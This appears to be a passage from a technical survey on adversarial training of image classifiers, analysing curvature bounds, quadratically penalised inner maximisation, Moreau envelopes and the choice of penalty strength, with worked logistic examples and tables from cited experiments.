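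A finite ρ may still be too large to be useful. Softplus with sharpness parameter β, log(1 + exp(βt))/β, approaches ReLU as β grows, but its second derivative has a maximum of β/4 at t = 0. Srinivas and colleagues use β = 1000 to imitate ReLU in their experiments, which gives a maximum of 250. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that low-curvature activations also largely prevent robust overfitting.

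Randomised smoothing also removes kinks, by adding noise to the input. For a yes-or-no classifier with Gaussian input noise of standard deviation s, Singla and Feizi prove that every Hessian eigenvalue of the probability of "yes" lies between −1/s² and 1/s². With s = 0.5, the smoothed probability is weakly concave with ρ = 4, even if the original classifier is a ReLU network whose output jumps from 0 to 1. The bound applies to the probability, not to its logarithm, which the cross-entropy loss uses.

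### Estimating ρ

A bound computed from the weights alone holds for every input. Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of vᵢ σ(aᵢ·x + bᵢ) over its units, where σ is the activation. Its Hessian is

Σᵢ vᵢ σ″(aᵢ·x + bᵢ) aᵢ aᵢᵀ

so each unit bends the output only along its own weight vector aᵢ. Singla and Feizi replace σ″ by its largest possible value where vᵢ is positive and by its smallest where vᵢ is negative. The result is a fixed matrix whose top eigenvalue is an upper bound on ρ for this output. With softplus units, the smallest value of σ″ is 0, so units with negative vᵢ drop out altogether. This bound therefore makes use of the fact that only upward curvature counts.

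For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi add up the curvature that each hidden layer contributes. A layer's contribution is at most the product of three factors:

- the largest absolute value of σ″;
- the square of the largest slope from the input to that layer;
- the largest slope from that layer to the output.

Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, or their absolute entries, across layers gives a bound on the slopes. These products can grow exponentially with depth, and the bound no longer distinguishes upward from downward curvature.

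Restricting the slope of each layer limits the products. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if no layer increases the distance between two inputs, the bound for the whole network is the sum of the bounds for its layers. Srinivas and colleagues similarly constrain layers during training. They fix the norms of the linear layers at one, limit the slope of the batch normalisation layers, and learn the sharpness β of each softplus layer with a penalty on large values.

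A bound that holds only near the clean input can be much smaller than a global one. For the logistic loss with ‖w‖ = 10, the global bound is ρ = 25. If a correctly classified input has y w·x = 5 and ε = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm, the perturbation can change y w·x by at most 1. It therefore stays at or above 4, where s(1 − s) is at most 0.018, so the loss is weakly concave with ρ of about 1.8 over the allowed set. Singla and Feizi compute such local bounds for two-layer sigmoid networks on MNIST and use them to certify a distance within which the prediction cannot change. For an ordinarily trained network, the average certified distance rose from 0.50 to 0.58. For deeper networks, a straightforward version of the local bound brought no significant improvement.

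Power iteration measures the curvature at a single input without computing the whole Hessian H, which for a CIFAR-10 image has 3072 rows and columns. Start with a random vector z, multiply it by H, rescale the result to length one, and repeat. The vector turns towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. If that eigenvalue is negative, say −λ, it describes downward curvature and says nothing about ρ. Running the iteration again on H + λI and subtracting λ from the result gives the largest eigenvalue of H itself. Each multiplication needs only two gradients, since

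Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h

for a small step h. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately use a step that is not tiny, so that the estimate reflects how the gradient changes across a neighbourhood. For a ReLU network, this makes the answer depend on h. Across the kink of |t|, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1, the formula returns 2/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks.

Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the Hessian at each training point, but this check is only approximate because ρ must also cover the points in between. A softplus unit with β = 1000, for example, has a second derivative of 250 at t = 0 but only 0.05 at t = 0.01, so samples can easily miss the narrow peak. Sampling therefore gives a lower bound on ρ, while the weights give an upper bound. Both bounds change as training changes θ, so a value of ρ measured at the start may not remain valid.

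### Measured curvature

The two kinds of estimate can differ by a very large factor. Singla and Feizi measured both for fully connected networks with 1024 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST against their own attack. For each pair of true class and runner-up class, they took the largest Hessian eigenvalue over the test images, then averaged over the pairs. The table compares this average with the bound computed from the weights, with and without a training penalty on that bound.

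| Network | Measured, no penalty | Bound, no penalty | Measured, penalty 0.01 | Bound, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 2 layers | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Tanh, 2 layers | 13 | 108 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Tanh, 3 layers | 134 | 17,768 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Tanh, 4 layers | 914 | 37,148,156 | 1.9 | 12 |

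Without the penalty, the bound for the four-layer tanh network is about 40,000 times the measured value, so a quadratic penalty based on it would allow the adversary almost no perturbation. With the penalty, the bound is less than seven times the measured value in every row. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly (from 98.2% to 97.8% for the four-layer sigmoid network), and that network's accuracy under PGD rose from 83.0% to 94.7%. The bounds and measured values are for the margin, not the loss, so they do not directly estimate ρ for cross-entropy training.

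Low curvature also made the inner problem solvable. Singla and Feizi attacked an ordinary two-layer sigmoid network by minimising the margin within a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, and could prove that they had found the worst perturbation for only 5% of images. A curvature penalty of 0.03 raised this to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.8% to 98.3%.

Adversarial training also lowers curvature, though it does not penalise it directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN and trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. They then computed the Hessian eigenvalues of the loss at 100 random test images. The eigenvalues shrank sharply on both datasets, and only a few had been large before.

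If the loss is nearly linear, one attack step finds almost as strong a perturbation as twenty. The results for the CIFAR-10 network after the extra training are consistent with this. With ε = 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, its accuracy before the extra training was 38.0% under one-step FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards it was 61.0% and 56.9%. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature also rose from 0.43 to 0.90. In a linear classifier this cosine is exactly 1, because both point along w.

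Srinivas and colleagues report results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with the near-ReLU softplus as the baseline activation. The gradient and Hessian norms in the table are averages over test images. CURE, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises how much the gradient changes over a short step in a direction that increases the loss. The last column is accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm, the perturbation size used in adversarial training.

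| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 77.4 | 37.6 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 77.0 | 64.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 76.5 | 61.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 77.2 | 61.1 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 77.3 | 39.7 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 77.3 | 63.4 |

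Adversarial training reduced the average Hessian norm by a factor of twelve. Smaller gradients explain part of this drop, but the ratio of Hessian norm to gradient norm, averaged over images, also fell from 271 to 64.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks are robust because their curvature is lower. Their evidence is that CURE, which never trains on adversarial examples, raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. The table above suggests that a smaller gradient norm matters more than lower curvature. CURE reduced the gradient norm as much as a direct gradient penalty did, and the two were about equally robust. The low-curvature network without a gradient penalty had a Hessian norm five times smaller than the ordinary network's but was barely more robust. Curvature mattered more for larger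 perturbations. At ε = 0.2, combining the low-curvature design with the gradient penalty gave 42.7% accuracy, compared with 38.1% for the gradient penalty alone.

Adversarial training does not make curvature small in absolute terms. Singla and Feizi found that MNIST networks trained with PGD and no curvature penalty still had high curvature. The average Hessian norm of 501 in the table is not an estimate of ρ. It could be too high, because the norm includes downward curvature, which does not affect ρ, or too low, because ρ must bound the upward curvature at the worst point.

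The required value of ρ also depends on which inputs are checked. Srinivas and colleagues report that Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images. A value of ρ that holds at every training point may therefore be far too small for new inputs.

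## How a quadratic penalty makes the inner problem strongly concave

If subtracting (ρ/2)‖δ‖² makes the loss concave, subtracting a little more makes it strongly concave. Fix θ, a clean input x₀ and its label y, and write f(δ) for the loss at x₀ + δ. The penalised adversary maximises

F(δ) = f(δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²

so a perturbation pays off only if it raises the loss by more than the penalty. The maximum of F is the penalised surrogate φ_γ, and δ* is the perturbation that attains it.

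If f is ρ-weakly concave and γ > ρ, then F is (γ − ρ)-strongly concave. To prove this, add back part of the penalty:

F(δ) + ((γ − ρ)/2)‖δ‖² = f(δ) − (ρ/2)‖δ‖²

The right-hand side is concave by the definition of weak concavity. So F + ((γ − ρ)/2)‖δ‖² is concave, which means that F is (γ − ρ)-strongly concave.

The difference γ − ρ is the concavity margin. Sinha and colleagues prove the same result with the smoothness constant L in place of ρ. Centring the penalty on a point other than the clean input only adds a linear function to F, which moves the peak but doesn't change the margin.

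The earlier two-parameter loss 2aδ + b + δ² shows the threshold at work. Its second derivative in δ is 2, so ρ = 2, and

F(δ) = 2aδ + b − ((γ − 2)/2)δ²

For γ > 2 this is a downward parabola with its peak at δ* = 2a/(γ − 2). At γ = 2 it is a straight line, which has no maximum unless a = 0, and for γ < 2 it is an upward parabola.

### One maximiser and a fast search

A strongly concave function has at most one maximiser. F also has at least one, because it lies below a downward parabola and so falls towards minus infinity in every direction. Concavity alone would not ensure that a maximiser exists. For example, −e⁻ᵗ is concave but increases towards 0 without ever reaching it.

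If f is also L-smooth, then F is (L + γ)-smooth, and a gradient step of size 1/(L + γ) is

δ ← (Lδ + ∇f(δ)) / (L + γ)

Each gradient ascent step shrinks the current perturbation towards zero and then adds a multiple of the loss gradient. By the linear rate for strongly concave functions, each step reduces the squared distance to δ* to at most (L + ρ)/(L + γ) of its previous value. With L = ρ = 10 and γ = 30, that fraction is one half, so seven steps reduce the squared distance to less than 1% of its initial value. Sinha and colleagues start the ascent at the clean input (δ = 0), which is at most ‖∇f(0)‖/(γ − ρ) away from δ*.

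One gradient is also enough to tell how good the answer is. If the ascent stops at δ̂, where F has gradient r, then

‖δ̂ − δ*‖ ≤ ‖r‖/(γ − ρ)  and  F(δ*) − F(δ̂) ≤ ‖r‖²/(2(γ − ρ))

With a margin of 20 and a remaining gradient of length 0.1, the current perturbation is within 0.005 of the best one, and its value is within 0.00025 of the maximum.

At the peak the gradient of F is zero, so

∇f(δ*) = γδ*

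The best perturbation δ* equals the loss gradient at the perturbed input divided by γ, so δ* = 0 exactly when the loss gradient at the clean input is zero. The penalised adversary then leaves the input unchanged, even if a small perturbation would greatly increase the loss. In the example, δ* = 0 at a = 0 for every γ > 2, although δ = 1 or δ = −1 would raise the loss by 1.

### A surrogate that is smooth in the parameters

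With a single maximiser, Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient:

∇θ φ_γ(θ; x₀) = ∇θ ℓ(θ; x₀ + δ*, y)

The penalty does not depend on θ, so the outer step has the same form as in ordinary adversarial training, with δ* in place of the PGD perturbation.

Sinha and colleagues also bound how fast this gradient changes. Their lemma uses three constants:

- L_θθ bounds the change in the parameter gradient ∇θ ℓ per unit of movement in θ;
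- L_θz bounds the change in the parameter gradient per unit of movement in the input;
- L_zθ bounds the change in the input gradient per unit of movement in θ.

The proof first bounds how far the best perturbation moves. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the maximisers for parameters θ₁ and θ₂. At δ₁ the input gradient of F is zero under θ₁, so under θ₂ its length is at most L_zθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Strong concavity makes that length at least (γ − ρ)‖δ₁ − δ₂‖. Hence

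‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ ≤ (L_zθ/(γ − ρ)) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

The parameter gradient changes for two reasons: θ has moved, and so has the perturbed input. Adding the two effects gives

‖∇φ_γ(θ₁) − ∇φ_γ(θ₂)‖ ≤ ( L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ/(γ − ρ) ) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

In the example the bound is exact. Substituting δ* gives φ_γ = b + 2a²/(γ − 2), whose gradient in (a, b) is (4a/(γ − 2), 1). The loss is linear in a and b, so L_θθ = 0, and the other two constants are both 2. The lemma's bound is therefore 4/(γ − 2), which is exactly the rate at which the gradient changes with a. The gradient no longer jumps at a = 0, as it did under the size limit. At a = b = 0 it is (0, 1), so a descent step lowers b and leaves a unchanged.

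With this smoothness, the generalisation bound of Xiao and colleagues no longer contains the term that more data cannot shrink. But the bound requires a learning rate no larger than the reciprocal of the outer smoothness constant, which grows without limit as γ approaches ρ. Near that threshold, the outer function bends very sharply where it used to have a kink, so the bound holds only for small steps.

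The inner search never reaches δ* exactly. If it stops at a point δ̂ where F is within τ of its maximum, strong concavity puts δ̂ within √(2τ/(γ − ρ)) of δ*, so the error in the parameter gradient is at most L_θz √(2τ/(γ − ρ)). A small margin γ − ρ slows the search and also makes training more sensitive to its errors.

### The surrogate as a Moreau envelope

The same construction has a long history in optimisation under another name. The Moreau envelope of a function g, with parameter λ > 0, is

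g^λ(x) = min over z of [ g(z) + (1/(2λ))‖z − x‖² ]

J.-J. Moreau introduced it to smooth convex functions that have kinks. To obtain the surrogate, let g be minus the loss as a function of the input, and set λ = 1/γ. Changing the sign turns the minimum into a maximum:

φ_γ(θ; x₀) = −g^(1/γ)(x₀)

The perturbed input x₀ + δ* is the proximal point of x₀, so results about Moreau envelopes of weakly convex functions apply directly to the penalised adversary. *On the Moreau envelope properties of weakly convex functions* (Renaud, Leclaire and Papadakis, 2025) collects and proves these results. Its parameter λ corresponds to 1/γ, so its condition λρ < 1 is equivalent to γ > ρ.

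With θ and the label fixed, two clean inputs a distance d apart have perturbed versions at most dγ/(γ − ρ) apart, so the perturbed input changes continuously with the clean one. If the loss is differentiable, the clean input can be recovered from the perturbed input z as z − ∇ℓ(z)/γ, where ∇ℓ(z) is the loss gradient at z. Two different clean inputs therefore never lead to the same perturbed input.

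The envelope also has a gradient in x₀, equal to γδ*, even where the loss has a downward kink. *Variable Smoothing for Weakly Convex Problems with Non-Euclidean Directions* (2026) gives the smoothness constant of an envelope as 1/λ when λ ≤ 1/(2ρ), so the surrogate is γ-smooth in the clean input when γ ≥ 2ρ. Training requires smoothness in θ, which depends on the constants in the lemma of Sinha and colleagues.

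Taking the envelope can increase the loss's upward curvature. As a function of x₀, the surrogate is weakly concave with constant γρ/(γ − ρ), which is larger than ρ, and Renaud and colleagues show that a quadratic can attain this bound. At γ = 2ρ, the bound is 2ρ, twice the original. The penalty makes the search over δ concave for each clean input, but the resulting maximum need not be a concave function of that input.

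The surrogate falls as the penalty grows and approaches the clean loss as γ tends to infinity. Its rate of change is

∂φ_γ/∂γ = −½‖δ*‖²

Renaud and colleagues state the corresponding formula without the factor of one half, but the factor appears in their proof. The surrogate is a maximum of functions linear in γ, so it is convex in γ. Its slope therefore never decreases as γ rises, so ‖δ*‖ never grows.

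### From a penalty to a size limit

Adversarial training usually starts with a limit ε on the Euclidean length of δ. Let m be the maximum loss under that limit. For every γ ≥ 0,

m ≤ φ_γ + γε²/2

For any allowed δ, the loss f(δ) equals F(δ) + (γ/2)‖δ‖². The first term is at most φ_γ and the second is at most γε²/2, so f(δ) is at most φ_γ + γε²/2.

Suppose that ε = ‖δ*‖. Then δ* is allowed and its loss is φ_γ + γε²/2. No allowed perturbation has a higher loss, so δ* solves the size-limited problem. If δ* is not zero, it does not solve the problem for any other ε. If ε is smaller, δ* is too long to be allowed. If ε is larger, a slightly longer perturbation in the same direction is allowed and has a higher loss, because the loss gradient at δ* is γδ*, which points outwards. When δ* = 0, whether it solves the problem for other values of ε depends on the loss. Zero is a solution for −‖δ‖² at every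 ε, but not for the example with a = 0.

The bound holds for γ below ρ too, but there nobody can compute φ_γ reliably, and a value of F from a failed search is too low to serve as an upper bound. With γ > ρ, an imperfect search still yields a valid bound:

m ≤ F(δ̂) + ‖r‖²/(2(γ − ρ)) + γε²/2

where r is again the gradient of F at δ̂. Together with the lower bound from PGD, this brackets the true worst case. Sinha and colleagues propose evaluating a bound of this kind, averaged over examples, on test data.

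The tightest bound for a given ε comes from minimising φ_γ + γε²/2 over γ. The derivative in γ is (ε² − ‖δ*‖²)/2, so a smaller γ improves the bound when the perturbation δ* is shorter than ε, and a larger γ improves it when δ* is longer. The bound is tightest when ‖δ*‖ = ε, provided this happens at some γ > ρ. In the example with a ≠ 0, the length 2|a|/(γ − 2) takes every positive value, so every positive radius has a matching γ, but when a = 0, none does.

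Singla and Feizi used this duality to prove that an attack had found the worst perturbation when the perturbation's length equalled the radius. They also reverse the argument to find the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. Let f be minus the margin, and suppose δ* lands on the boundary, where f = 0. Any other δ on the boundary has F(δ) = −(γ/2)‖δ‖², which cannot exceed F(δ*) since δ* maximises F, so δ is at least as long as δ*. For MNIST networks with two, three and four layers, Singla and Feizi found provably closest points on the boundary in 44%, 23% and 20% of cases, respectively. So even when the curvature bound is valid, there is often no matching γ above the threshold.

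### A different radius for each example

Training uses the same γ for many examples, but the length of δ* varies between them. Take a linear classifier with the logistic loss and ‖w‖ = 2, so that ρ = 1, and set γ = 2. The perturbation has length 0.84 for an example on the decision boundary, 0.02 for an example classified correctly with y w·x = 4, and 1.00 for an example misclassified with y w·x = −4. A size limit of ε would give all three perturbations length ε. With the penalty, perturbations are short for examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently, because the loss is nearly flat there.

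Averaging the bound over n examples shows which problem this adversary solves. For any perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ,

average loss ≤ average φ_γ + (γ/2) × average of ‖δᵢ‖²

Equality holds at the maximisers δᵢ*, so they give the highest average loss among all sets of perturbations whose mean squared length is no greater than theirs. A single γ therefore corresponds to one budget shared by the whole training set, and the adversary allocates that budget where it raises the loss most.

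### Replacing the size limit or adding a penalty inside it

The penalty can replace the size limit, as in Boţ and Böhm's formulation, or be used together with it. The table gives the maximisers for the two-parameter example with γ = 3, and with δ limited to between −1 and 1 when the size limit is kept.

| a | Size limit only | Penalty only | Penalty inside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
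| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At a = 1, the penalty alone produces a perturbation twice as long as the limit allows. For images, a perturbation that large might be visible or even change the correct label. At a = 0.25, both penalised searches stop halfway to the true worst case.

Keeping the limit costs little. F is still strongly concave over the ball, so it has one maximiser there, and projected ascent converges at a linear rate. The smoothness lemma also survives, because the proof by Sinha and colleagues covers maximisation over a convex set. Write φ̄ for the maximum of F within the limit. Then

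φ̄ ≤ m ≤ φ̄ + γε²/2

so the penalty lowers the worst-case loss by at most γε²/2. Moreover, whenever the penalised search ends on the surface of the Euclidean ball, it has found the true worst perturbation. The penalty there is γε²/2, the largest value it takes anywhere in the ball. A perturbation that wins despite the largest penalty also wins without one. The row for a = 1 is such a case.

With the limit, a much weaker penalty can also be enough, because ρ only has to hold over the allowed set. In the earlier logistic example with ‖w‖ = 10, this lowers the threshold for γ by a factor of about 14. The drawback is that a local ρ differs between examples.

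### Why the penalty uses the Euclidean norm

Image attacks mostly limit the ℓ∞ norm, but a penalty of (γ/2)‖δ‖∞² does not ensure that the inner problem is strongly concave, because the squared ℓ∞ norm does not curve in every direction. For example, if an image has two pixels and the perturbation is (1, t), the largest change stays at 1 as t varies between −1 and 1, so the penalty stays at γ/2. If the loss is (ρ/2)δ₂² with ρ > 0, the penalised loss still bends upwards along this line, however large γ is.

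Sinha and colleagues point out this failure and a related practical difficulty. The slope of the penalty is nonzero only for the pixels with the largest change, so an ordinary gradient step penalises only a few pixels at a time. They work around this by alternating a plain gradient step on the loss with a step that cuts every change larger than some level β down to β. They choose β so that the total amount removed equals c times β, where c is the step size times the penalty strength. With c = 1, changes of 5, 3 and 1 become 2.67, 2.67 and 1. β can be found by sorting the changes by size. This method makes the penalty act on all the large changes at once, but it does not restore concavity, and they present it as a heuristic that their computational guarantees do not cover.

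An unsquared distance also fails, because the penalty γ‖δ‖ rises at a constant rate along any straight line out from the clean input and so adds no curvature along that line.

For a loss such as the logistic, whose slope is steepest far from the decision boundary, *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) shows that the surrogate equals the clean loss if γ is at least that steepest slope, because the adversary gains nothing by moving the input, and is infinite otherwise.

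The squared Euclidean norm avoids both problems because it has the same curvature in every direction. It also works if the adversary can change only some of the pixels, such as a small patch, since F remains strongly concave in those pixels.

Combining a Euclidean penalty with an ℓ∞ limit keeps the strong concavity, but the penalised problem can approximate the size-limited problem less closely. If every one of d pixel values changes by ε, the squared Euclidean length is dε², so the gap between φ̄ and m can be as large as γdε²/2. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3072 and ε = 8/255, this is about 1.5γ, compared with 0.005γ for a Euclidean limit of 0.1. For γ above about 1.5, this bound on the gap under the ℓ∞ limit exceeds 2.3, the cross-entropy loss of a model that guesses uniformly among ten classes. The test for having found the true worst case also becomes much stricter, because the search must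 end at a corner of the allowed set, with every pixel changed by the full ε.

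## Choosing the penalty strength

The inner problem is strongly concave only if γ exceeds ρ, but raising γ beyond ρ weakens the adversary. How much it weakens depends on the gradient of the loss at the clean input, g = ∇f(0), and on how fast the gradient changes away from that input.

### Bounds from the clean gradient

Suppose that f is ρ-weakly concave and γ > ρ. Applying the quadratic upper bound at the clean input and subtracting the penalty gives

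F(δ) ≤ f(0) + ⟨g, δ⟩ − ((γ − ρ)/2)‖δ‖²

The right-hand side is largest at δ = g/(γ − ρ), where it equals f(0) + ‖g‖²/(2(γ − ρ)). If f is also L-smooth, there is a matching lower bound:

F(δ) ≥ f(0) + ⟨g, δ⟩ − ((γ + L)/2)‖δ‖²

Setting δ = g/(γ + L) shows that the maximum of F is at least f(0) + ‖g‖²/(2(γ + L)). The surrogate therefore exceeds the clean loss by an amount between

‖g‖²/(2(γ + L)) ≤ φ_γ − f(0) ≤ ‖g‖²/(2(γ − ρ))

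The length of the perturbation obeys similar bounds. At the peak, ∇f(δ*) = γδ*. Smoothness allows this gradient to differ from g by at most L‖δ*‖, so ‖g‖ is at most (γ + L)‖δ*‖. Strong concavity gives the other side:

‖g‖/(γ + L) ≤ ‖δ*‖ ≤ ‖g‖/(γ − ρ)

When γ is much larger than L and ρ, the upper and lower bounds are close. For example, at γ = 10L with ρ = L, the upper bounds are 22% above the lower ones. The surrogate is then close to f(0) + ‖g‖²/(2γ), so training on it amounts to ordinary training with a small penalty on the squared length of the input gradient. The Hessian H at the clean input contributes only gᵀHg/(2γ²), which shrinks faster than the gradient penalty as γ grows.

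The CIFAR-100 comparison by Srinivas and colleagues showed that a gradient penalty can still be useful. But a large γ also makes the coefficient 1/(2γ) small, so the penalty does little to reduce the gradient during training.

### The limit on reach

Near the threshold, the upper bound ‖g‖/(γ − ρ) grows without limit and is no longer informative. A different bound applies if the loss gradient never exceeds some length G. Since δ* = ∇f(δ*)/γ, the perturbation is at most G/γ long. In the concave regime γ > ρ, so

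‖δ*‖ < G/ρ

For any γ above ρ, a perturbation can have length r only if the slope of the loss at the perturbed input is greater than ρr.

Measurements by Srinivas and colleagues suggest how restrictive this can be. Taking the average gradient and Hessian norms of their ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network as G and ρ gives a limit of about 0.003, whereas the attack in the same experiment used perturbations of length 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.016 for the adversarially trained network and 0.064 for the low-curvature network with a gradient penalty. Averages can misstate both constants, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that reducing curvature can lengthen the adversary's perturbations far more than fine-tuning γ can.

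### A logistic example

Take a linear classifier with the logistic loss and ‖w‖ = 4, so that ρ = ‖w‖²/4 = 4. Let the clean input have a logit margin y w·x₀ of 2, which puts the decision boundary at distance 2/4 = 0.5. Only movement along w changes the loss, so the best perturbation moves a distance t straight towards the boundary, and

F = log(1 + exp(4t − 2)) − (γ/2)t²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4/(1 + exp(2 − 4t)) = γt, which is easy to solve numerically. The second derivative of the loss along w lies between 0 and 4, so the downward curvature of F in that direction is between γ − 4 and γ. The condition number in the table is γ/(γ − 4), and the number of ascent steps needed grows in proportion to it. The clean loss is 0.127, and the loss at the boundary is 0.693.

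| γ | Length of δ* | Bounds on the length from ‖g‖ | Loss at the perturbed input | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.078 | 0.040 to 0.119 | 0.170 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.053 to 0.477 | 0.234 | 5 |
| 4.1 | 0.316 | 0.059 to 4.77 | 0.391 | 41 |

The gradient at the clean input almost completely determines the perturbation at γ = 40, but gives very little information about it at γ = 4.1. At γ = 4.1, the bound G/γ = 4/4.1 = 0.98 is much tighter than 4.77.

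Even at γ = 4.1, the perturbation covers less than two thirds of the distance to the boundary. Lowering γ to 4.01 lengthens the perturbation to 0.408 but raises the condition number to 401. Close to the threshold, the remaining distance shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of γ − ρ (by a Taylor expansion around the boundary), so halving it multiplies the condition number by about eight.

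### Confident examples never cross the boundary

The perturbation in the example never reaches the boundary for any γ > 4. To see why, let M > 0 be the logit margin of a correctly classified input, and compare two perturbations along w. One leaves a logit margin of −u, on the wrong side of the boundary, and the other leaves +u. The difference in their losses is exactly u, since

log(1 + eᵘ) − log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) = u

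The perturbation that crosses has length (M + u)/‖w‖, and the other has length |M − u|/‖w‖. Crossing therefore costs an extra penalty of 2γMu/‖w‖², which equals γMu/(2ρ) because ‖w‖² = 4ρ. The net advantage of crossing is

u (1 − γM/(2ρ))

If γM > 2ρ, this is negative for every u > 0, so every point beyond the boundary has a lower value of F than its mirror image. F is also decreasing at the boundary, so the maximiser lies strictly on the correct side. When γ > ρ, the condition γM > 2ρ holds for every input with M ≥ 2.

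A logit margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. In the concave regime, the penalised adversary therefore cannot make a linear logistic classifier misclassify an input if the classifier gives the correct class at least this probability. This holds for every ‖w‖, even when the boundary is very close to the input. For example, with ‖w‖ = 100 and M = 2, a perturbation of length 0.02 would reach the boundary, but ρ is 2,500, and a penalty this strong prevents the adversary from crossing it.

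A stronger penalty also protects inputs that the model classifies less confidently. In the example with ρ = 4, the adversary can cross the decision boundary only if M < 1 (a probability below 0.73) when γ = 8, and only if M < 0.2 (a probability below 0.55) when γ = 40. The adversary still raises the loss on the other inputs, but the model classifies the perturbed versions used in training correctly.

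### Below the threshold

One might try to strengthen the adversary by setting γ slightly below ρ. The same classifier shows what can go wrong. Take an input with a logit margin of 3, at distance 0.75 from the boundary. At γ = 2.7, F has two local maxima:

| γ | Nearer peak | Value of F there | Farther peak | Value of F there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.10 | 0.058 | 1.36 | 0.027 |
| 2.6 | 0.11 | 0.059 | 1.45 | 0.126 |

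Between these two values of γ, the global maximum jumps to the far side of the boundary. The mirror argument shows that the jump occurs at γ = 2ρ/M = 8/3, where crossing the boundary brings neither a gain nor a loss, so the peaks at 0.106 and 1.394 are equally high. At this value, a tiny change in γ or θ can move the best perturbation by almost 1.3.

Gradient ascent from the clean input climbs to the nearer peak in both cases. At γ = 2.6, it would return a value of F less than half the true maximum, and the outer step would then train on the wrong perturbation.

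The condition γ > ρ is sufficient for a single peak, but not necessary. For this input, the second peak appears only when γ falls below about 2.93. When γ is between 2.93 and 4, the function is not concave, but ascent still finds its maximum. A value of γ below ρ may therefore work on most examples and fail on a few.

The gradients from the inner search can reveal some of these failures. For any two perturbations δ and δ′, weak concavity implies

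⟨∇f(δ) − ∇f(δ′), δ − δ′⟩ ≤ ρ‖δ − δ′‖²

Dividing the left-hand side by ‖δ − δ′‖² gives a lower bound on ρ. If that bound exceeds γ, the penalty is too weak to guarantee concavity. In the example, the slope of the loss rises from 1.08 at t = 0.5 to 2.92 at t = 1, so ρ is at least 3.7. The test can prove that γ is too small but not that it is large enough.

Experimenters often have no such guarantee. Sinha and colleagues report MNIST results for two values of γ. Boţ and Böhm trained convolutional networks with penalties that correspond, in the convention with the factor of ½, to γ of about 1.5 for MNIST and 5 for both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They give no estimate of ρ in their account of the experiments. Even for a linear logistic classifier, ρ is above 1.5 once ‖w‖ exceeds about 2.5.

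### The cost of a small concavity margin

As γ approaches ρ, the inner search becomes harder, and so does the training problem as a whole. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2025) bounds the computation needed by a simple method. Each iteration takes one descent step on θ and one ascent step on δ, both computed at the current (θ, δ), with a much smaller step size for θ.

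Their condition number is κ = S/μ. The constant μ is the strong concavity in δ, and S is a joint smoothness constant, which bounds how fast the full gradient in θ and δ changes as both move. If the unpenalised loss has joint smoothness S₀, the penalised problem has μ = γ − ρ and S at most S₀ + γ, so

κ ≤ (S₀ + γ)/(γ − ρ)

This κ can be much larger than the condition number in the logistic example, which measured curvature in δ alone.

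The step sizes have to differ because the best perturbation moves as θ changes, by up to κ times as far as θ itself. With θ fixed, one ascent step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the squared distance to the best perturbation. For the ascent to keep up, θ has to move slowly, and Lin and colleagues use step sizes of 1/S for δ and 1/(16(κ + 1)²S) for θ. The number of gradient evaluations needed to find a θ where the gradient of the surrogate is no longer than τ is then at most a constant times

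(κ²SΔ + κS²D²)/τ²

where Δ is how far the surrogate starts above its minimum and D is the diameter of the allowed set. The guarantee is that some iterate meets the tolerance, not that the last one does. Boţ and Böhm prove a bound of the same form for alternating steps, with the initial distance to the best perturbation in place of D, so theirs also covers training with a penalty and no size limit.

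With noisy gradients, as in training on random batches, the leading term grows like κ³/τ⁴, and the theorem of Lin and colleagues also requires a batch size that grows like κ/τ². The table shows how κ depends on γ in the most favourable case, S₀ = ρ.

| γ/ρ | Limit on ‖δ*‖ | κ | κ² | κ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 G/ρ | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.20 G/ρ | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 G/ρ | 3 | 9 | 27 |
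| 1.5 | 0.67 G/ρ | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 G/ρ | 21 | 441 | 9,261 |

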